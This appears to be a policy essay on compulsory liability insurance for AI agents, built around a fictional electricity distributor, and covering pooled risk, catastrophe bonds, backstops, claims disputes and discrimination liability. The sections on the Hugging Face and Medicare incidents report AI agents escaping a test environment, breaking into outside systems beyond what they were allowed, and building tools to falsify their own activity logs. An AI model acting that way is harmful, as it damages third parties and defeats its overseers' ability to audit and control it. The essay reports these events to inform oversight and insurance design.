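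Insurance normally becomes safer as an insurer adds customers. Suppose 100 utilities each have a 10% yearly chance of an €8 million accident, and their accidents are independent. The insurer expects ten accidents a year. It will have no more than 17 in 99% of years, so €136 million is nearly always enough to pay the claims.

Now suppose 40 of every 100 utilities use the same model, and there is a 2% chance each year of an update that causes an accident at all of them. This adds little to average claims, but the bad year becomes much worse:

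| Utilities in the pool | Average claims per utility in a normal year | The same in a 1-in-100 year if accidents are independent | The same in a year with a bad update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | €0.8 million | €1.36 million | €3.7 million |
| 1,000 | €0.8 million | €0.98 million | €3.7 million |
| 10,000 | €0.8 million | €0.86 million | €3.7 million |

Adding utilities brings the third column close to the average but does nothing for the last one. Xu and colleagues prove this in general. If a common failure happens with probability q, the variance of the average claim, a measure of how widely it swings from year to year, approaches

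q(1 − q)(s − i)²

as the pool grows. Here s is the average claim in a year with a common failure and i is the average in other years. In the example, the typical swing (the square root of the variance) cannot fall below about €400,000 per utility, half the average claim in a normal year.

The insurer of 100 utilities would need €368 million after a bad update. That is more than two and a half years of premiums at €1.39 million a year per utility. If each of the 40 accidents cost the full €100 million instead of €8 million, the update would cost €4 billion.

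Reinsurers can help to some extent by pooling AI losses with losses from hurricanes and earthquakes, which a faulty model does not cause. However, if a reinsurer covers several AI insurers, their customers may all use the same model. Insurers also invest their premiums, and an AI disaster could reduce the value of those investments just as claims arrive.

The accumulation factor in the pricing formula is a poor way to charge for this risk. It adds €320,000 to Lindal's premium if its agent gives one dangerous order in 10,000, and €3.2 million if it gives one in 1,000. The chance of a bad update is the same in both cases, so a fixed charge for each model would make more sense. Lindal might then pay less if it chose a model that few other utilities use, though that model would probably have a shorter safety record.

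### Limiting what the policy pays

Insurers currently deal with accumulation risk through exclusions and low limits. Trout and colleagues recommend that policies exclude losses from upstream model failures until insurers can manage them. Such an exclusion would protect the insurer but defeat the purpose of a mandate.

If the law instead allowed a lower limit of €5 million per utility for model faults, the 40 accidents would cost the insurer €200 million rather than €320 million. The law should specify who else would pay the remaining €120 million.

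Insurers can also limit how many customers they accept from each model provider. They would need to record which model each customer uses, which Trout and colleagues say nobody does systematically. The record costs little to keep and would also be useful with any of the other remedies.

### Sharing the losses across the industry

A mutual insurer could cover model faults, but one owned by utilities would work badly if most of them used the same model. Trout and colleagues propose a mutual owned by frontier AI developers. Its losses would be less correlated, because a bad update at one developer need not affect the others' models. The members could also fund safety research together and refuse to cover a reckless developer.

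Such a mutual would have few members. If five equal members had to provide $20 billion, each would owe $4 billion. The members also compete with one another and might not want a shared insurer to examine their models.

Alternatively, a law could make every developer contribute after a disaster that the responsible company cannot pay for, much as reactor owners do under the Price-Anderson Act. This is easier than persuading rivals to form a mutual. But as in the nuclear scheme, careful developers would pay as much as careless ones unless their shares depended on safety. Legislators would also have to decide how to treat models that anyone can download, because the developer may earn nothing when a utility runs one.

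AI developers' promises to pay later are risky. Trout and colleagues warn that a serious AI failure could cause a collapse in AI investment. Developers might then owe billions just as their funding disappeared. Money already paid into a fund would be much safer for victims.

### Selling the risk to investors

AI Frontiers proposes that developers issue catastrophe bonds. Investors put money into a separate company, which keeps it in safe assets, and the developer pays them interest. If a disaster meets the conditions in the bond, the money goes towards compensation and the investors lose some or all of it. Because the money is already set aside, victims do not depend on the developer staying solvent.

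The essay assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and annual payments of 10% to 14% of the money invested. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, together they could obtain $350 million to $500 million of cover. The essay suggests the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, especially if governments required developers to take part. Even a market of that size would cover only a small part of a loss as large as the one caused by the CrowdStrike outage.

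Utilities could use the same idea. Suppose 100 of them jointly bought a €300 million bond that paid out if one model's fault caused accidents at ten or more of them. At the same rates, each would pay €300,000 to €420,000 a year. The accumulation factor adds €320,000 to Lindal's premium, which would cover only the lower end of that range.

A bond's payment conditions are hard to write. If investors pay only after a court awards damages, the payout should match the harm, but victims may wait years. A bond that pays when an AI system does something measurable, such as gaining control of too many computers, pays sooner but might pay for a harmless event or fail to pay for a harmful one. AI Frontiers suggests setting the money aside when the event occurs and releasing it once a court confirms liability.

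The proposal would also charge each developer according to an independent safety index, which nobody has yet built. Its authors argue that investors' refusal to buy the bonds could show that AI is riskier than developers or regulators had assumed. Refusal could also mean that investors did not understand the product. Trout and colleagues see investors' lack of information as a serious obstacle, and note that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover. Investors may also dislike losing money on the bonds when their AI shares are falling, though some could offset this by betting against technology shares.

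### A government backstop

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to provide limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than $50 billion, and almost none above that. Only a government could pay for most of a larger disaster.

The September 11 attacks showed what can happen without an agreed plan. Insurers excluded terrorism from new policies, so airlines and builders could not meet the insurance requirements in their loans. Flights stopped and major construction projects stalled until the government intervened. Property damage came to about $42 billion in 2026 dollars, but the total economic cost was about $150 billion. Much of the wider loss came from public fear, so better insurance would not have prevented all of it.

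Private insurers returned to the market after the US government created its terrorism insurance programme in 2002. However, Trout and colleagues call the programme a straight subsidy and cite a 2011 study by Michel-Kerjan and Raschky as evidence that it created moral hazard. The government charges insurers no upfront premium for this protection, and taxpayers would bear much of the worst loss, so an insurer has less reason to avoid covering too many buildings in one city. Free government protection for AI insurers could similarly encourage them to cover too many users of one model.

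A fee would reduce this problem. If the government thought there was a one in 500 chance each year of having to pay $40 billion, it could charge $80 million a year, and charge more for riskier or more widely used models. In Britain, insurers share terrorism losses through a mutual called Pool Re, which the government backs. It was set up after the IRA bombed London in 1992 and 1993, and since 2018 it has also covered physical damage from cyberterrorism.

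CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop but introduce it in stages, once there are enough data to set the terms. Abraham and Sharkey expect private insurers to cope without one, but CSIS replies that a backstop would cost nothing if it never had to pay. But a free guarantee could make insurers and developers less careful even if the government never paid a claim.

The law would have to define which events qualify. CSIS recommends specifying the type of model failure, the minimum total loss and the official who decides. It cites the case of the drug company Merck, whose insurers argued that a war exclusion applied to the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. The parties did not settle the $1.4 billion dispute until January 2024.

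### How the layers could fit together

CSIS describes a version of the nuclear scheme for AI, based on its reading of the paper by Trout and colleagues. Private insurers would pay about the first $500 million, and an industry fund would pay the next tens of billions. The government would pay only above that. Catastrophe bonds could provide part of the industry's layer:

| Layer | Who pays | Possible amount | Main difficulty |
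|---|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers | About $500 million | The largest AI policies now pay $50 million |
| Second | AI developers, through a mutual or compulsory payments | Low tens of billions of dollars | Developers may be short of money after a disaster |
| Part of the second | Investors in catastrophe bonds | $350 million to $500 million at first | High cost, and disputes over when to pay |
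| Third | The government | Losses above the industry's layer | Moral hazard, unless it charges for the risk |

Suppose the industry's layer is $20 billion. If a faulty model did $4 billion of harm, private insurers would pay $500 million and the industry $3.5 billion. If it did $60 billion of harm, the government would pay the remaining $39.5 billion.

The $500 million first layer has to apply to the whole event. If it applied to each utility separately, and the $4 billion of harm came from 40 accidents of $100 million each, private insurers would have to pay all of it, and few would sell cover on those terms. The law would also need to divide the $500 million among the insurers, perhaps in proportion to the claims against their customers.

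Lindal's own insurer should cover accidents that Lindal alone causes, such as a fire that starts because a technician entered the wrong location for a switch, up to the €100 million limit. The industry's layer should pay only when a fault in a shared model harms the customers of several operators. Lindal's insurer would then save money by blaming the model, and the developer by blaming Lindal. Under a pay-first rule, the insurer would pay victims before that dispute is settled and recover the industry's share later.

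## Monitoring the insured system and settling claims

Lindal's insurer priced the policy for one version of the agent, with a specific workload and set of permissions. Any of these can change within weeks, so the insurer has to keep checking them after the policy starts.

Trout and colleagues expect insurers to start with frequent audits, repeating the technical tests about every three months and examining all the operator's safeguards once a year. Operators would have time to repair any faults before a second check, and those that failed to repair them would pay more or lose their cover. Later, insurers would get much of the information automatically from the companies that supply AI models and cloud computing.

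### What the model provider can see

The model company knows which model version Lindal's agent uses, how often the company blocks the agent's requests and whether the safety filters are on. Records of the agent's actions can also show whether it stops for human approval when it should. The insurer needs only counts of these events, so Lindal would not have to send it network diagrams that an attacker could use. If Lindal ran a downloaded model on its own computers, no outside company would have this information.

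The model company also has an interest in any dispute, because its data might prove that its model caused an accident. The insurer should therefore collect the data regularly and keep its own copy.

Monitoring can also cause disputes. In *Why continuous monitoring will define AI insurance*, the British law firm Browne Jacobson expects arguments over gaps in the logs, slow responses to alerts and known problems that nobody fixed. Some of these could go against the insurer. If the insurer received data in May showing that Lindal's engineers had stopped reading the orders they approved, but did nothing before a fire in August, it would struggle to argue that Lindal had hidden the problem.

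### One year of changes

Lindal's policy starts in January, when the agent can operate 900 rural switches. It requires Lindal to tell the insurer before it changes the model, gives the agent control of more switches or removes a human approval step.

| Month | What happens | What the insurer does |
|---|---|---|
| March | Nothing changes | Tests the agent on 3,000 new situations and finds no dangerous orders |
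| May | The developer offers a version with a new language model | Repeats the tests. The new version passes, and Lindal installs it on 1 June |
| July | The agent is giving 5,000 orders a month, a rate of 60,000 a year instead of 50,000 | Raises the yearly premium by 20%, from €1.39 million to €1.67 million |
| September | Lindal wants the agent to operate 600 switches in the city | Estimates that the average accident would now cost €12 million instead of €8 million, and raises the yearly premium to €2.5 million |
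| November | Lindal wants to stop having engineers approve reconnections | Refuses |

The insurer refuses in November because it has too little evidence about the new model. Engineers have reviewed 2,000 reconnections since June, and an independent check found no dangerous orders among them. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one in 667. With 4,800 reconnections a year, that would mean about seven dangerous orders a year, with only the interlock to stop them. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) similarly advises organisations to give agents more autonomy only as the evidence for their safety improves.

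If Lindal made the change anyway and said nothing, the insurer would still have to pay victims. It could then recover the money from Lindal and end the policy after giving the regulator 60 days' notice.

### A wrong order blacks out a hospital

In December a storm damages a cable near the fictional Northgate Hospital. An engineer tells the agent to isolate the cable, but the agent opens the switch that supplies the hospital. Lindal's limit on mass disconnections does not stop the order, because the order cuts off only one customer, and the interlock blocks only dangerous reconnections. The hospital's generator takes 11 minutes to start, and two patients suffer lasting injuries.

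Lindal's engineers take manual control, restore the supply and suspend the agent's account. They also call the insurer's emergency line. Cyber insurers already offer such lines, along with pre-approved lawyers and investigators. Trout and colleagues want AI insurers to add specialists who can find a fault in a running agent and return it to a safe state, though few firms do this work yet.

Returning the agent to an earlier version could destroy evidence, so the specialists first copy the logs, the agent's instructions and the network map it was using. The hospital needs power before they finish copying, but the agent can stay off until then.

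The patients claim €3 million, and the hospital claims €1 million for ruined medicines and damaged equipment. Lindal is strictly liable for both, so the insurer pays the €4 million without waiting to find out who was at fault. It then collects €1.3 million from Lindal, which owes the first €1 million and 10% of the rest.

The hospital also lost €2 million from cancelled operations. The compulsory cover does not include purely financial losses, so the hospital would have to rely on its contract with Lindal or prove negligence. American courts usually ask whether a company took reasonable care in deploying and supervising its AI, according to Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers*.

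### Separating a model fault from a configuration fault

Operators tend to blame the developer, and developers reply that the operator set up the agent badly or gave it too much access. Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, expects many such disputes. Each company may also have its own insurers, which then argue over who pays first (SDV Law, *Beyond Privacy and Regulation*).

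At Northgate, investigators find that Lindal renumbered its switches in November but did not update the agent's map. The hospital's switch now has the number that used to belong to the damaged cable's switch. A sensor reading should have warned the agent, because the switch was carrying a heavy current and a damaged cable would not. The investigators rerun the incident in a simulator 200 times for each combination of model and map:

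| | Outdated map | Correct map |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | Wrong switch in 8 runs | Wrong switch in 0 runs |
| New model | Wrong switch in 130 runs | Wrong switch in 1 run |

The old model usually detected the odd reading and referred it to an engineer, while the new one usually went ahead. The accident was therefore unlikely without both the new model and Lindal's outdated map, and more runs will not identify either as the sole cause. The insurer's tests in May missed the problem because they used correct maps.

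A third company, the agent developer, may share the blame. The investigators also run the new language model without the developer's software, a test that Trout and colleagues suggest. Given the same information, the model asks for help in 190 of 200 runs. The developer had told the agent not to interrupt engineers during storms, and this instruction probably contributed. The developer can answer that the instruction caused little trouble with the old model.

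These records would help to settle the argument:

| Record | What investigators can learn from it | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| The switch's automatic record | Which switch opened, and when | Lindal |
| Everything the agent received, including the map and sensor readings | Whether Lindal gave it false information | Lindal |
| The agent's steps and the tools it used | Where it went wrong | Lindal or the developer |
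| The exact model version and settings | Whether an update changed its behaviour | The model company |
| Notices about the update, and the tests that followed | Who knew about the change and who should have caught the problem | All three companies |

Some evidence may be missing, for example because the model company has withdrawn the old model or the agent read a web page that has since changed. Researchers are trying to explain a model's decisions by examining its internal workings, but Trout and colleagues doubt that investigators will soon be able to rely on this method.

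Suppose a court puts 40% of the blame on the developer, which then owes €1.6 million of the €4 million. If the insurer and Lindal divide this amount in proportion to what each paid, the insurer gets €1.08 million and Lindal €520,000. The insurer can avoid the liability cap in Lindal's contract by taking over the patients' own claims.

If the policy excluded faults in other companies' models, whether the insurer paid anything would depend on the same argument. Trout and colleagues consider such an exclusion practically unenforceable without detailed logs.

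### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI (2026) says it had switched off some safeguards for the test. The models found a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI used to install programs, and exploited it to reach the internet. They then used stolen credentials and further flaws to take the test's answers from Hugging Face's database.

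Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company detected and stopped the attack without knowing whose AI was responsible. The company reconstructed events from a log of more than 17,000 actions. Safeguards on commercial AI models blocked its requests for help because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it used a downloadable model on its own computers. An insurer's response team should have such a model ready.

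OpenAI identified its models as the attackers five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Rosanes explains in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* that most cyber policies require a human attacker, or malicious code that a human deployed. Hugging Face's insurer could argue that the incident involved neither. OpenAI's liability insurer could argue that its policy covers the negligence of people and companies, not the independent actions of an AI agent. Neither company has disclosed a claim, so nobody knows whether their insurers would make these arguments.

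The insurer Trium Cyber points out in *When an AI model went rogue* that Hugging Face had nothing to do with the test. No contract for the test could therefore settle who should pay. A policy that covered only claims from "users" of the AI would not have helped Hugging Face, which was not using the models that attacked it. Nor would it help the people near Lindal's power lines, who do not use Lindal's agent. A compulsory policy should cover anyone the AI harms.

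The duty drafted for Lindal covers anyone who suffers injury or property damage, but it would probably not cover a break-in like this one, which mainly exposed data and took up staff time. If legislators want to cover such losses, they have to add unauthorised access to other people's computers to the list of covered harms.

Rosanes also reports that the agents spent days developing tools to falsify their own activity logs. This is another reason to keep Lindal's logs out of its agent's reach.

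### The Medicare portal

Another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website in June, but nobody noticed at the time. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents released to parliament, in Australian time:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme |
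| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | Staff see the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw |

OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of program files and created a small test file, but that there was no evidence it had seen patients' records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admits that the access was unauthorised and apologises for how it responded. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI wanted to finish investigating before sending a detailed account, and now accepts that it should have shared its early findings sooner.

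Delays like this can leave a company without cover for a claim. Suppose a developer's claims-made policy ended on 31 August, and a victim claimed in September over a June break-in that the developer had discovered in mid-August. The old policy would normally pay only if the developer had told the insurer about the break-in by 31 August. The new policy might exclude the break-in because the developer already knew about it. Lindal's compulsory policy avoids this gap because it is an occurrence policy.

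Logs also have to be kept long enough to be used as evidence. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to record the incident, by which time any logs kept for only 30 days would have been gone. Lindal should keep its logs for several years, because injured people may not sue until long after an accident.

Faster notice from OpenAI would not have eliminated the delay, because the email's contents took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator. Services Australia has also been slow to report its own data breaches. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of 165 notices that the agency sent to the privacy regulator over seven years. In 71% of cases, the agency had known about the breach for at least 50 days before notifying the regulator.

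### Why companies bury what they find

Suppose a full investigation at Northgate would reveal that an engineer warned Lindal's managers about the outdated map. The hospital could use the warning to prove negligence and win its €2 million. If the hospital had an even chance of obtaining the investigation report, writing it would cost Lindal €1 million on average. Other utilities could use the report to prevent the same accident, but Lindal would gain nothing from that.

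Lindal's lawyers might therefore tell the investigators to restart the agent and write down as little as possible. As in cyber insurance, the insurer might accept this. An insurer that covered ten utilities that used the same agent would have a stronger reason to find the fault, since it would pay for the next accident too.

Strict liability reduces the problem, but Lindal would still worry about a fine, its share of the blame in the dispute with the developer, and the hospital's other claim.

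### Getting the findings out

Trout and colleagues want governments to make companies disclose severe AI incidents, much as American rules require listed companies to disclose serious cyber incidents. After the Medicare case, a drafter could require a brief notice within 72 hours of discovery and a full report later. The duty should apply to developers as well as operators, because the developer may be the only one that knows about an incident.

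Trout et al. and CSIS propose a database at NIST, the American standards agency, for voluntary reports of near misses and minor incidents. They model it on aviation, where pilots report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. CSIS calls the database the cheapest of its four proposals and says the other three depend on it.

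Reports from power grids would be harder to keep anonymous. If a country has five large distributors and only one had a storm that week, everyone will know which one sent the report.

Victims could also lose evidence if the law kept too much out of court. As a compromise, American air accident law bars victims from using the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash in a lawsuit for damages, but lets them use its investigators' factual findings. A similar rule would let the Northgate patients see the agent's logs while keeping the investigators' opinions and recommendations out of court. The hospital might then find it harder to prove negligence, and legislators would have to decide whether the gain in safety was worth that.

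Trout and colleagues also want insurers to pool their claims data and require a structured report before they settle a major claim. Lindal's insurer could not withhold victims' payments until it received a report, but it could make Lindal pay a larger share of the loss if Lindal refused to provide one.

Today's public data would not help much with pricing Lindal's policy. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that merely use AI barely appear. Claims data can also take a year or more to reach underwriters, whereas operators can report near misses the same week.

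### Signs that the scheme is not working

A regulator can start by comparing premiums with test results. If one distributor's agent gives one dangerous order in every 10,000 and another's gives one in every 1,000, the second distributor's expected claims per order are ten times higher, other things being equal. If both pay about the same in premiums per order, their insurers are ignoring the tests.

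Audits that nobody fails are another warning sign. If five of 100 operators are unsafe and an audit has an 80% chance of catching each one, the chance that all 100 pass is about one in 3,000. The regulator should count failures before operators make repairs, and could test auditors with planted faults, as insurers can test red teams.

Other signs appear in the everyday records:

| Sign | Likely problem |
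|---|---|
| Developers release new models every few months, but insurers never change a policy's terms | Operators are hiding changes, or insurers are ignoring them |
| Operators report fewer near misses, but the equipment's automatic records show as many as before | Staff have stopped reporting |
| Insurers learn about accidents from victims or the news | Operators are not giving notice |
| Insurers settle large claims without establishing the cause | Nobody wants a record of what went wrong |
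| The same fault causes accidents at several operators | Findings are not reaching the companies that need them |

Mandatory insurance will make it harder to tell whether insurance itself prevents accidents, because there will be no uninsured operators left for comparison. Trout and colleagues cite a German survey in which cyber losses at insured businesses rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy, though the insured businesses may have been more careful to begin with. A government could preserve a comparison for a while by starting with electricity and adding water a year later, provided both industries had already been recording near misses in the same way.

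## Covering statistical discrimination and other slow harms

When Lindal's agent cut off Northgate Hospital, the staff noticed at once, and investigators could find the mistaken command and when the agent gave it. Lindal also ranks customers in debt to decide whom to disconnect first, and that ranking could be unfair to some of them for years before anyone noticed.

A blackout is an acute harm, meaning damage from an identifiable event. Chronic harm builds up over many small decisions and shows only when someone adds them up. Liability policies suit acute harm much better:

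| | Blackout at Northgate | Biased debt ranking |
|---|---|---|
| When the harm happens | One night in December | A little every week, for years |
| Who knows about it | The hospital and both patients | Almost nobody, because customers can't see how Lindal treats other people |
| Loss per victim | More than €1 million | A few hundred euros |
| Evidence | The log of a single order | A comparison of thousands of customers |
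| Which policy pays | The one in force that night | Open to dispute |

### Lindal's disconnections in figures

Suppose Lindal wrongly disconnects some customers each year, for example by treating a late payment as a missed one. The annual rate is 2.6% among its 200,000 customers from an ethnic minority and 2.0% among other customers. Nobody at Lindal intended the difference. The system has learned that people who pay in cash on irregular dates often default, and members of the minority are more likely to pay that way.

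At 2.0%, Lindal would wrongly disconnect 4,000 members of the minority a year. At 2.6%, it disconnects 5,200, or 1,200 more. If each of those 1,200 people loses €400 in spoiled food, reconnection fees and missed work, together they lose €480,000 a year.

The compulsory policy drafted for Lindal covers only injury and property damage, so it would pay at most for the food. Suppose Lindal also buys a policy for discrimination claims, with a deductible of €500,000 a year. The yearly loss is €480,000, so the insurer never pays, however long the gap lasts. If the policy treated six years of disconnections as one loss of €2.88 million with one deductible, the insurer would pay €2.38 million.

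Few customers would claim in either case. A lawyer would cost more than €400, and someone whose power goes off has no reason to suspect discrimination. Even with Lindal's figures, none of the 5,200 could show that they were among the extra 1,200. About 77% of the 5,200 would have lost their supply at the lower rate too, so these customers face the same problem as the Vioxx patients. They could still complain about an ordinary billing error.

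### How many records it takes to find the gap

An auditor can estimate how many customers to check in each group with a standard formula:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

Here p and q are the two groups' rates of wrongful disconnection. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm (the significance level) at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real gap of size p − q (the power) at 80%. For rates of 2.0% and 2.6%, the auditor needs about 9,800 customers from each group, and would expect about 196 wrongful disconnections in one sample and 255 in the other. With only 1,000 customers from each group, the chance of detecting the gap falls to about one in seven.

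Lindal has enough customers for this. A water company with 5,000 customers in the minority would need about two years of records. Someone also has to work out which disconnections were wrongful and which group each customer belongs to. EU data protection law generally restricts the recording of ethnicity, although the AI Act makes some exceptions for detecting and correcting bias.

The four-fifths rule, a common shortcut, misses the gap. Under this rule, which American agencies adopted for hiring in 1978, a group's success rate should be at least 80% of the most successful group's rate. Suppose Lindal applies it to the customers it keeps connected, leaving aside those it rightly disconnects. The minority's rate is 97.4%, which is 99.4% of the other group's 98.0%, so the ranking passes. It would fail only if Lindal wrongly disconnected more than 21.6% of the minority each year. Comparing wrongful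 disconnections instead shows that the minority's rate is 30% higher.

### A biased score in American hospitals

In a 2019 study in *Science*, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues measured this kind of harm in a commercial algorithm that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. They examined the records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at one large teaching hospital. Patients with risk scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for the extra-care programme.

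Among patients whose scores were at the programme's cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help. The developer had trained the algorithm to predict a patient's cost as a stand-in for illness. But at the same level of illness, Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year, partly because they had less access to care. The researchers calculated that removing the gap in illness between Black and white patients with the same score would have raised the Black share of patients who qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

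The developer found the same pattern in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It worked with the researchers to build a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

This is strong evidence that a widely used system can allocate an essential service unfairly without anyone intending it, but it would be much weaker evidence for an insurance claim. The study measured who qualified for help, not how many people got sicker without it, so an insurer couldn't calculate what the hospital owed. The patients probably didn't know they had a score, and the researchers found the bias only because they could compare scores with medical records.

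### Which year's policy pays

Insurers have faced slow harm before. People who breathed in asbestos often fell ill decades later, by which time the manufacturer might have bought 30 yearly policies from several insurers. Between 1980 and 1982, American appeals courts gave three different answers about which policies applied. One court chose the policies in force when the worker was exposed, and another chose the policy in force when the disease appeared. A third held that every policy from first exposure to diagnosis applied, and let the manufacturer choose one to pay in full.

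The answers would matter as much to Lindal. Suppose insurer A covers the first two years of the biased ranking, insurer B the next two and insurer C the last two. Each yearly policy has a €500,000 deductible, and the bias comes to light in the sixth year.

| Rule | What the insurers pay |
|---|---|
| Each year's policy pays for that year's harm | Nothing |
| The policy in force when the harm began pays for all of it | A pays €2.38 million |
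| The policy in force when someone discovers the harm pays for all of it | C pays €2.38 million |
| All six policies share the loss and a single deductible | A, B and C pay about €793,000 each |

Disputes like these are expensive. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated that about 730,000 Americans had made asbestos claims by 2002, and that defendants and insurers had spent about $70 billion on the claims. Claimants received only about 42% of that after legal and other costs.

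A legislator can decide beforehand which insurers must pay. The simplest rule for victims would let them claim the full amount from any insurer that covered the operator while the harm was building up, and leave the insurers to divide the cost among themselves.

### From disputes to exclusions

Gradual pollution led to similar disputes. In 1966 American insurers rewrote their standard liability policy to cover gradual damage as well as sudden accidents, but from 1970 they excluded pollution unless it was "sudden and accidental". Courts then disagreed about whether an unexpected leak that lasted for years counted as sudden.

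In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, which made companies pay to clean up old waste sites even if the dumping had been legal at the time. Insurers faced claims on policies they had priced decades earlier without accounting for such a law. In 1986 insurers removed nearly all pollution cover from the standard policy, and they were excluding asbestos too. Companies that wanted pollution cover had to buy it separately, usually on a claims-made basis.

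AI insurers have introduced exclusions before any wave of losses comparable to the one pollution insurers faced. Pollution insurers had sold cover without knowing what liabilities future laws would impose on their customers. An insurer that sells Lindal an occurrence policy for discrimination takes the same risk, because a court or parliament could later widen Lindal's liability for decisions Lindal is making now.

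### One claim or thousands

Insurers also have to decide whether many small losses count as one claim. The British bank TSB faced this question after its sales staff gave customers bad advice about pensions. It paid about 22,000 customers more than £125 million, an average of roughly £5,700. Its insurance had a £1 million deductible for each claim, and every customer's claim was far below that. TSB argued that all the claims had one cause, its failure to train the staff properly. In 2003 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the policy did not let TSB combine them on that basis.

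Combining claims can leave a policyholder worse off. Suppose Lindal's ranking caused €30 million of harm over six years and the policy paid up to €5 million per claim. If all the harm counted as one claim, the insurer would pay at most €5 million. If it counted as six yearly claims of €5 million, the insurer would pay €27 million after the deductibles. Whether each side argues for one claim or several will therefore depend on the size of the loss.

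Trout and colleagues suggest that AI policies specify the "unifying factors" that make several losses count as one. But if Lindal's policy combined only the claims caused by the same version of the model, and the developer replaced the model every three months, six years would contain 24 separate losses of €120,000 and the insurer would again pay nothing. A better policy would combine all claims in which the same ranking system disadvantaged the same group, even if the developer updated the system between claims.

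### Whether an insurer may cover discrimination

American courts and regulators generally distinguish between a company's intentional and unintentional discrimination. California law bars insurance for a policyholder's own wilful acts. New York's insurance regulator has allowed cover for unintended discrimination since 1994, but not for a company's own intentional discrimination. The reasoning is that a company would have less reason to avoid deliberate wrongs if insurance covered them.

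Some insurance covers unintended discrimination. CSIS notes that employment practices insurance, which covers claims by workers and job applicants, still applies to discrimination by AI hiring tools. Some of these policies also cover claims by customers. But an operator is unlikely to recover much from the company that supplied its model, because AI companies' liability caps usually apply to employment discrimination too.

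Standard American liability policies also exclude harm that the policyholder "expected or intended". Until someone checks Lindal's ranking, the gap counts as an accident. Once an audit finds it, Lindal can expect another 1,200 extra disconnections next year, and its insurer can refuse to pay for them. An operator that checks for bias may therefore lose cover that it might have kept by not checking.

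Insurers are right not to pay indefinitely for a fault that Lindal knows about and does not fix. But the policy could cover the harm up to the audit and for 90 days afterwards, while Lindal corrects the ranking. At €480,000 a year, those 90 days would cost about €118,000.

### Unintended discrimination in American law

Liability insurance does little for victims who have no legal claim. In employment, Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act prohibits unintended discrimination, which American lawyers call "disparate impact". Workers who show that a practice puts their group at a disadvantage win unless the employer proves that the practice is job-related and necessary. Even then, the workers can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative.

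The federal government has largely stopped enforcing this idea. Insurance Journal's *USDOT Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) traces the retreat to an order President Trump issued in April 2025. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) rested on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers to engage in racial discrimination, because they made employers liable for unequal results regardless of their likely intent.

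Other agencies have followed. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has given up disparate impact cases. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw its hiring guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule.

None of this repeals Title VII. As National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) explains, workers can still sue, and state agencies can still enforce their own laws. Customers of an American power company are in a weaker position because Title VII covers only employment. Title VI of the same Act applies if the company receives federal money, but the Supreme Court decided in 2001 that private individuals could not sue under Title VI rules on disparate impact. Between December 2025 and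 July 2026, the Justice, Interior, Transportation, Agriculture and Labor departments removed disparate impact from their versions of those rules. A customer whose power is cut off might therefore have to rely on state law.

The change could also affect whether insurance pays. The departments kept the option of using statistics on unequal outcomes as evidence that a company discriminated on purpose. If a court accepts such evidence, unequal outcomes that an insurer could have covered as unintended become intentional discrimination, which many states don't let insurers cover.

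National Law Review advises employers to have lawyers direct any analysis of their workforce data, so that the analysis is harder for opponents to obtain. Lindal would probably be just as cautious if an insurer asked it to audit its ranking.

### Unintended discrimination in European law

Lindal's customers would have a better claim because Lindal is in the EU. A 2000 directive prohibits racial discrimination in services offered to the public. This includes indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule puts one ethnic group at a particular disadvantage. A company can defend such a rule by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Collecting debts is a legitimate aim, but Lindal would struggle to show that it needs to disconnect people who have paid.

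The EU's highest court has applied this directive to an electricity distributor. CHEZ, which supplied power in Bulgaria, had mounted its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, too high for customers to read easily, and at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. CHEZ said it was preventing theft and tampering. In 2015 the court held that the practice could be discriminatory and left the final decision to the Bulgarian courts. Unlike those meters, which anyone on the street could see, Lindal's ranking is not visible to its customers.

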